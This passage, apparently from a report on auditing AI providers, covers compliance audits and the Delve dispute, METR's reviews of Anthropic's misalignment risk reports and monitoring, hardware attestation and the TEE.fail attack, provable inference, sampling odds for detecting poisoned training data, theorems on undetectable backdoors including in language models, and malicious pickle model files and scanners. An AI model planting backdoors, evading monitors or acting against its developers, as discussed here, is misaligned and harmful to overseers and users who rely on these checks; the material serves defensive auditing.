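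Neither type of report covers systems outside the description or changes made after the examination. If a provider replaces its model in July, a Type II report for January to June contains no evidence about the new model. The auditor also tests the controls the company has, which doesn't require anyone to try to break in. Suppliers are a partial exception to this narrow scope, because TechInformed cites AICPA guidance that under criterion CC 9.2 an auditor can report a breakdown in how a company manages its vendors.

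For ISO certification, a certification body audits the company's management system against ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 and issues a certificate, normally for three years with shorter audits in between. The auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and follows up on failures. Customers usually receive the certificate and its statement of scope, but not the detailed test results found in a SOC 2 Type II report. They can't tell, for example, how many former employees' accounts the auditor sampled or whether any were still open.

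ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It addresses the problem that an experienced auditor of office networks may not know what to ask about training data. But the certificate still covers the management system, and a company could run that system well and still release a model that somebody had poisoned before the company downloaded it.

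### The dispute over Delve

Reports and certificates are worth little if the auditor didn't do the work. In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that this had happened with customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software and services for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. The post alleged that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that then rubber-stamped the reports. It also alleged that Delve told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements, and that its "US-based auditors" were Indian certification mills operating through American shell companies.

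The group, made up of former customers who compared notes, worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It said 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

Delve denied the accusation. It said that it doesn't conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. Delve responded to the charge that it supplied pre-filled evidence by saying these were standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Four days after its first response, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

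How damning the figure of 493 is depends on which parts of the reports matched. Companies that buy the same software and start from the same templates will describe their controls in much the same words, which is consistent with Delve's answer. Matching test results would be far harder to explain, because hundreds of companies are unlikely to have had the same staff changes, repairs and mistakes. A customer with a single report could not have noticed either kind of match, and few people ever see hundreds of SOC 2 reports side by side because companies normally share them only in confidence.

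The Tech (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. This business decision didn't establish whether the accusation was true. TechInformed's account of the dispute includes no finding by a regulator or professional body, but it cites the AICPA's rule that auditors must be independent both in fact and in appearance. An audit firm that regularly gets clients from one platform has a reason to keep that platform happy, even if every report it signs is honest.

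IANS Research warns that companies that relied on the reports may be liable if their certifications turn out to be flawed. The Tech notes that some of Delve's clients handle American health data, which federal law protects. LiteLLM, a certified software company that suffered a breach the same month, said it would seek new certificates with another compliance firm and independent auditors. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification.

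### How much an auditor needs to see

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the provider shows too little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which means they can send a system inputs they choose and record its outputs. These outputs definitely come from the system, whereas a document about the training process may describe something else. The auditor can also repeat the test after the developer changes the model, and the developer needn't reveal its code or data.

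They acknowledge that black-box tests have blind spots and can't show whether developers follow good practice. These gaps are large for a security audit, since no set of questions to a chat assistant will reveal how many administrators can read its logs. They also assume that the auditor is testing the system customers use, which may not be the case when a gateway forwards requests to other companies' models.

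Cen and Alur decide how much more access to give an auditor by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and asks what evidence would overturn it. If the law presumes that a provider complies, the auditor has to find evidence of a failure and needs enough access to look for it. If the law presumes that the provider doesn't comply, the provider has to produce evidence that it does. The second presumption seems better for access controls, because the provider already has the records.

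In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards. But the internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

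A reader of the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. This is one case, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its monitoring without testing the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

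METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In February 2026, the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with the help of non-public material and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes a new arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a workplace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

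Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

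METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trivial detail or the main evidence.

### Letting outsiders check the running service

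Even an auditor with full access sees the service only during the audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during tests. An AI provider could likewise show auditors one program and run another for customers.

Hardware attestation lets a customer's device check the server's software each time it connects. The server's processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its contents, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the measurement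 with a list of approved software. If the measurement is on the list, the device encrypts its request so that only the protected software can read it.

The measurement shows the customer only that the server runs a particular file, so somebody also has to inspect that file. Apple publishes the software images that run on the servers of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too heavy for an iPhone, and enters their measurements in a public log that accepts only additions. Outside researchers can inspect the images, and an Apple device sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple also removed the remote-login tools that its administrators could have used to look inside a running server.

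Other companies have commissioned security firms to examine similar services and publish what they find. In a 2025 review of Google's Private AI Compute, NCC Group found a weakness in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. An attacker who studied the timing of traffic might, in some conditions, have worked out who sent a request. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the pattern. NCC Group also reported three flaws in the attestation system that an attacker could have used to disrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes.

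WhatsApp uses protected hardware to run AI on private messages, and the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in what that hardware measured. The server loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider could have used them to run other code while the attestation still looked correct. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed the flaw. Readers of a published review can judge whether a flaw like this matters to them, which they can't do with an ISO certificate. But the company under review usually still pays for the review and sets its scope.

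Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on server processors from Intel and AMD. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered the attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also used the attack to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. WireTap, published earlier that month, was a similar attack on an older type of memory.

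Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection because the attacker needs physical access to the server. A data centre's staff have that access, and they are among the people attestation is supposed to keep out. A customer who relies on attestation therefore still needs evidence about locks, cameras and who may open a server, which an ordinary audit can supply.

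### Proofs that keep the model secret

Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in the chip with mathematics. A provider can use one to convince an auditor that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else about it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. Software then rewrites the model's computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, written C. The provider proves that it knows secret weights w such that

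C(x, w) = y

where x is the input and y is the output. The auditor checks the proof without seeing w. Neural networks also contain steps that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table computed in advance.

The proofs are slow to produce. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove one prediction by a simple statistical model that runs in 4.7 microseconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 0.14 seconds. For versions of an image classifier with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights, each proof took just under eight seconds. The time hardly varied because the software padded all the versions to the same size. For comparison, they cite older experiments in which trusted hardware added 5% to 113% overhead when running image models.

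A method that takes less computation is to prove only a random sample of answers and link the rest in a chain of hashes, so that the provider can't change them afterwards. When Scaramuzza and colleagues set the sampling rate at one in a thousand, the average time for the simple model fell to about 1.5 milliseconds per prediction. For a small neural network, the measured time at that rate was no longer than with no proofs at all, evidently because the software picked none of the 300 inputs in each run for a proof. A provider that cheats on a few requests has a good chance of avoiding detection at this rate.

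By November 2026 the method worked for a large language model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

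- The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests.
- One high-end AI chip, with help from 24 ordinary processor cores, proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up almost 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.
- Producing proofs costs about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

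Few providers would prove every answer at 72 times the normal cost. Proving one in a thousand would add roughly 7% to the computing bill, which a bank or a government might well pay to know that nobody had swapped the model. The auditor would have to choose which requests to check after the answers had gone out, because a provider that knew the sample in advance could use the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

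The checking software also needs to be checked. FlashProve includes a verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That verifier gave the same result as the faster everyday one on every test. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A customer of a gateway could use a zero-knowledge proof to check whether the promised model had answered. But Scaramuzza and colleagues caution that such evidence applies to the model the provider committed to, and that auditors need other checks to connect the evidence to the service in production. Neither a proof nor a hash reveals a backdoor that was already in the model.

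## What mathematics says an audit can and cannot detect

Even an auditor with full access to a service will miss some attacks. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the odds that random samples and automatic alarms will catch an attack. Backdoors are harder to reason about, but cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain kinds.

### Random samples

Suppose a training set of 10 million records contains 250 poisoned ones, about as many documents as researchers have needed to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. An auditor draws 4,000 records at random, the minimum that China's standard sets for checking one type of data by hand. If k of the N records are bad, each draw misses them with probability 1 − k/N. All n draws miss with probability (1 − k/N)^n, so the chance of catching at least one bad record is about

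1 − (1 − k/N)^n = 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 9.5%

The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor put each record back before drawing the next. This makes almost no difference when the sample is a small part of the whole. A more doubtful assumption is that the auditor recognises every poisoned record on sight. If the auditor recognises only one in ten, the chance of detecting poisoning falls to about 1%.

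The auditor would have to read about 120,000 of the 10 million records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 250 that the attacker planted. If a sample of 4,000 turns up nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7,500 records are bad, which is thirty times the number planted. A sample of this size is useful for measuring common problems, such as the share of objectionable text, but will usually miss a few records that somebody has hidden on purpose.

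Targeted checks can require much less reading than random ones. Suppose the provenance records show that one newly registered website supplied 20,000 of the records, and all 250 poisoned ones came from it. One in 80 records from that site is poisoned, so a random sample of 240 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling the whole dataset at random would take 500 times as much reading to reach the same chance. An attacker can remove this advantage by spreading the poisoned records over hundreds of long-established websites, so it makes sense to keep some random checks too, which an attacker can't plan around.

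Auditors often don't need to sample. Suppose 200 people have left a company and four of their accounts are still open. An auditor who checks 30 of the 200 at random has a 48% chance of including at least one of the four. A short script that compares all 200 leaving dates with the account records will find all four, provided both lists are complete.

### Why most alerts are false

Software can also scan every training record or every session on a service, but then false alarms become the problem. Take a service with a million sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it produces these results:

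| Sessions | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only 9.9 of about 1,010 alerts are real, or roughly 1%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, leads to the same figure:

P(malicious | alert) = P(alert | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(alert)

= (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

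People who hear "99% detection" tend to expect most alerts to be real because they overlook how rare attacks are. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to computer security and concluded that, contrary to earlier belief, the false alarm rate limits how well a detector can perform. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required false alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

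In the example, a perfect detection rate would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make half the alerts real, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. Reviewing the original detector's alerts at ten minutes each would take 21 people a full working day, every day.

The provider can set a stricter threshold, but then the detector misses more attacks. If detection fell to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.001%, analysts would get about 16 alerts a day, six of them real, and the detector would miss four attacks a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

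Another option is to run the same detector on fewer sessions. Suppose 2,000 sessions a day open the store that holds the model files, and five of the day's ten malicious sessions are among them. The detector would produce about five real alerts and two false ones. The other five malicious sessions would not be monitored, so this works only if the provider has chosen the right thing to protect.

Real providers don't know the numbers in the table. They can estimate the false positive rate by investigating alerts, but nobody has a list of the attacks that the detector missed. A single alert still has some value. In the first example, it raises the probability that a session is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, which may justify a quick second check that a program can run without alerting staff.

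### Attacks unlike the training examples

The calculation also assumes that the detector's 99% holds for the next attack. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. It works in close to a closed world, where the training data covers every category that matters. A detector for new attacks has plenty of ordinary activity to learn from but no examples of the attacks.

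Anomaly detection, the usual approach and the method behind user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), treats every departure from the norm as suspicious. This is safe only if the training data includes all normal behaviour, which it never does, because people change jobs, work odd hours and install new tools. An attacker may also behave normally, for example by copying a few files a day from an account that copies files every day.

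Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* lists other difficulties. Errors can do serious harm. A company that misses an intrusion may lose its model, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to get a stable picture of "normal". Finally, there is a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and a reason to act. A detector may report that an account's behaviour is far from its average, but the analyst still has to work out whether anyone has broken a rule.

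The 2010 paper also found that few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions, compared with other methods. That finding predates the term UEBA, so it is weak evidence about today's products, but the argument about missing examples doesn't depend on it. The paper does not rule out machine learning in security. Stanford lecture slides that draw on it advise developers to narrow the system's scope, prefer classification to outlier detection, and give analysts background information with each alert. The slides also suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter, then writing ordinary detection rules for them.

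### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Sampling a model's answers has the same weakness as sampling its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but random spot-checks will miss wrong decisions on inputs that rarely occur. The company may have planted a backdoor that turns any rejection into an approval when the applicant changes the last few digits of the loan amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

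A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a normally trained one. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

Their first theorem concerns auditors with black-box access. It shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a small component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Without the secret key, a tester has practically no chance of producing a new input with a valid signature, however many inputs they try and even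 if they have seen others that trigger the backdoor.

An auditor who reads the model's code might notice the extra component, because the construction doesn't hide it. The second theorem covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method of training a small network that classifies an input x by computing

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

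An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every gᵢ·x by a whole number plus roughly a half, which flips the sign of each cosine and reverses the decision. Telling the two distributions apart would be as hard as finding short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can find such vectors, and some encryption relies on this difficulty.

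The company can carry out this attack by running exactly the training program that the bank specified, on exactly the bank's data, and tampering only with the random numbers. An audit that checked the hashes of the code and data would find that they all matched.

### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem does not cover large language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 constructions for auditors with full access work only for networks with one hidden layer. They add that in the random Fourier features construction, someone without the key can alter inputs at least as effectively as the attacker can with it, so the undetectable backdoor gives the attacker no special power.

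Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for some deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor. An attacker with the key can take any input and find a distant one that the network treats as nearly identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently. The network's first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Commercial language models aren't built that way. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models by scrambling programs so that nobody can understand them, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

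The theorems also assume an attacker who controls the training process. An attacker who can only plant records in the data is weaker, as Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as harmless, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

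Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the secret was as hard to recover as a cryptographic key.

This result concerns working out a backdoor's trigger rule, for which the defender needs the complete model and enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Those examples usually come from simulated attacks or from the investigation of a real one. The result doesn't give an auditor a way to determine whether a model that has never misbehaved contains a backdoor.

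### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Anyone who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that more training can fail to do this, because an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

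A customer could also demand proof that the provider trained the model correctly. To guard against the attack on random numbers, the proof would have to cover those numbers too, or the customer would have to supply them. Such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They are also better suited to a customer who only rents computing power than to one who relies on the provider's expertise.

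*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to correct faults without first detecting them, and compares this to washing one's hands to remove unseen germs. The method does no harm if there are no faults. In the simplest example, a program adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit as a clock does, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and finally for the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. Each of the three requests has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

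Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict a quantity from a simple formula. If the true relationship is close to linear, the user can avoid asking the model directly about an input that an attacker may have targeted. Instead, the user asks about pairs of random points that lie on a line with that input, extrapolates from each pair to the input, and takes the median of the results. The basic version needs no training data, but the guaranteed limit on the error grows with the number of input features. With 50 features, the limit can be a thousand times the original model's error.

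The method works only if the model is accurate on average, which a modest random sample can confirm. The true answers must also follow a pattern from a known family, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees, and the user generally has to assume this. The method might suit a model that estimates a price from a few measurements. Correct answers to questions about a staff handbook follow no known pattern of this kind, so for a chat assistant the method remains an idea for future research.

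### What a hash tree proves

The operator of a signed ledger or public log, such as the one Apple keeps for its server software, needs a way to show that an entry is present without sending the whole log to everyone who asks. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, does this with very little data. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

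To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three other hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines that with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
3. The auditor combines that with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8 and compares the outcome with the published root.

If anyone has changed entry 3, the computed hash will not match the root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 hashes are enough for 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. With the common 32-byte hashes, that proof is 640 bytes long.

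The proof assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash and that the auditor has the same root as everyone else. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one root to the auditor and another to customers, so the people who rely on the log have to compare roots. They can also ask for a proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

None of this shows that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If an engineer approves a model file alone and the log records that two people approved it, the tree will protect the false entry just as it would a true one. The same goes for a dataset whose recorded source is wrong. The tree also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or one whose entry an intruder deleted before the operator published the next root.

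An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log. If each approver has to sign with a separate key, one engineer can't forge the second approval without stealing a key. The auditor can also compare the log with records that other people keep, such as door-entry records or the cloud provider's bill.

### When the cryptography fails

A digital signature is reliable only if nobody can forge it without the secret key. No one has proved this for any scheme in use. Researchers trust a scheme because many people have tried to break it and failed, but sometimes a new attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack found with an AI model that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems.

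On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

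An auditor can't tell from the statement whether a provider's model files carry the weakened kind of signature. If they do, an attacker who learned the method might be able to sign a malicious file in the provider's name, and the signature would pass every check. The attacker could also backdate the file, so even signatures with old dates would prove little unless an independent log had recorded them before the weakness became known.

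In the meantime, the auditor can ask where the service uses each algorithm and how quickly the provider could replace it. The US National Security Agency has called for this ability to switch, known as crypto-agility (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also recommends it, and encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

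The Cryptography Incident Review Group's assessment of a separate set of results also bears on the backdoor theorems. In those results, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a special algebraic structure, but the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones when applied to the current NIST standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without such structure, the kind that the theorem on random Fourier features relies on, and the group counts this as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. That is good for encryption, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will soon be able to detect backdoors that rely on the same lattices.

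## Tests of checks on model files and software

Most malicious model files found on Hugging Face are cruder than the backdoors in model weights that cryptographers have proved undetectable. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that almost all the malicious files use pickle, a file format that can run a program as soon as somebody loads the model. A scanner can look for such a program without understanding the model, and researchers have measured how often scanners detect these programs.

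### Why loading a model can run a program

Most AI developers work in Python, which has a built-in format, pickle, for saving almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it. Model libraries use these instructions legitimately, for example to call a function that reads weights into memory. But a file can name nearly any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Such a command runs during loading, before the model is used, and has the same rights as the account that loaded the file.

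In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format without such instructions. The file starts with a header listing each block of weights, its number type, its shape and its position in the file. The rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has passed independent security audits. A safetensors file contains no function calls, so an auditor doesn't have to judge whether they are harmless. The auditor still has to look at any Python scripts that came with the model, and the format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

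Pickle is still in use. In March 2025, about 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but looked only at ones created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast pickle is declining, but they do suggest that auditors are more likely to find pickle in older models.

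### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the function names with a list of dangerous ones. A restricted loader runs the file but allows only functions on an approved list. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate approved list for each model library by analysing the library's source code. Other tools load the model on an isolated machine and monitor the resulting requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection.

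Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models and compared four tools on them. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used the same files to test their own tool, ModelShield, against several others. The table combines both sets of results.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
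|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and known vulnerabilities | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Analysis of the instructions | 2 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One approved list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Approved list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 44 | 0 |
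| DynaHug | Compares behaviour with that of normal models | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Watches the model load and run | 47 | 0 |

The restricted loaders let no malicious file through, but they refused many harmless ones. Of PickleBall's 51 mistaken refusals, 44 involved one family of image-recognition models, YOLO, partly because the functions in those models are named inconsistently. The standard PyTorch loader refused 38% of the harmless test files. In a larger sample of popular repositories with only pickle models, 15% had at least one file that loader would refuse, so the test set was probably harder than everyday use. Refusals still matter because some libraries respond by switching off the protection. Flair, a text-processing library, does this to load its own models.

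DynaHug flagged every file, so its perfect detection rate in this test doesn't show that it can tell malicious files from safe ones. Its makers had trained it on text-generation models, and it flagged models for other tasks as suspicious. Fickling couldn't read PyTorch's archive formats.

ModelShield had no false alarms but caught only 56% of the malicious files. Ali and Case went through all 37 misses. In 23 cases the file ran but did nothing harmful, often just printing a message. Nine files needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, four failed before doing anything, and one was not malicious. Whether a file that only prints a message counts as malicious depends on the auditor's purpose, because it can't steal anything but someone has still put a program where there should only be a model.

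Qin and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then judges what each function is being used for. It flagged all the malicious files and 0.7% of the harmless ones. In the same study, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. That is 25%, about four times its rate of 6% on the PickleBall files, apparently because the test files differed.

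PickleBall, ModelShield and DITTO each did well in a comparison run by the tool's own developers. Attackers can also try a new file on the free scanners before publishing it, so scanners are likely to detect a smaller share of new malicious files than of known ones. Malicious files are far more common in all these benchmarks than on a real hub. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, even DITTO's false-positive rate would produce about 70 false alerts for each real one. In Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 public models, the older scanners together flagged 565, of which eight were malicious.

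Scanners are less consistent with other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test of a harmful file in the format of Keras, another model library. JFrog's scanner flagged the file as unsafe, but Protect AI's did not. Hugging Face runs both and shows the more severe result. For a company that can choose its formats, it seems simpler to accept only safetensors and have a scanner and a person check any exceptions.

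### Flaws in the software that serves models

A safe model file still needs inference software to run it and usually a gateway in front. Both accept data from outside, and the gateway often holds API keys for several providers. Their main classes of vulnerability are familiar from other server software:

| Vulnerability | What can happen | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of messages | A message runs a program on the server | Search the code for risky loading functions |
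| Missing sign-in | Anyone who can reach an internal port can give commands | Scan the network and try to connect |
| Memory errors | A malformed image or model file crashes or takes over the server | Feed the software huge numbers of odd inputs |
| Requests to internal addresses | A user makes the server fetch a private page | Test with addresses that it should refuse |
| Weak separation of customers | One customer's key opens another's logs | Try the same request from two accounts |

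Large models often run on several machines that send each other messages. Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama software and several other inference engines received these messages through a networking library called ZeroMQ and loaded them with pickle, so someone who could reach the network port could run a program on the server. The firm named this pattern ShadowMQ and found that it had spread because developers copied files between projects, sometimes line for line.

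The technology reporter Sharma lists Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server among the affected engines. Some of the copied files had a comment such as "Adapted from vLLM" at the top. A scanner that compares installed packages with a public list of vulnerabilities would miss copies like these, because the entry for the original flaw names Meta's software and vLLM is a different package. The auditor would need a tool that searches for similar code, or for any code that passes network data to pickle.

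The flaw in Meta's software, CVE-2024-50050, has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). On the usual scale, 6.3 is medium and 9.3 is critical. A provider that promises to repair critical vulnerabilities within seven days would have a week to fix this one under the higher score and perhaps months under the lower. The auditor should therefore ask which score the provider's policy uses.

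### What a signature on a model proves

Model files can also change between the developer and the machine that loads them. The industry group OpenSSF publishes a format for signing models, which usually consist of many files. Signing works as follows:

1. The software computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
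3. It signs the whole manifest, so nobody can combine the weights from one release with the settings from another without the mismatch showing.
4. It wraps the manifest and signature in an envelope, adds what a checker needs to verify them, and saves the result as a separate file beside the model.

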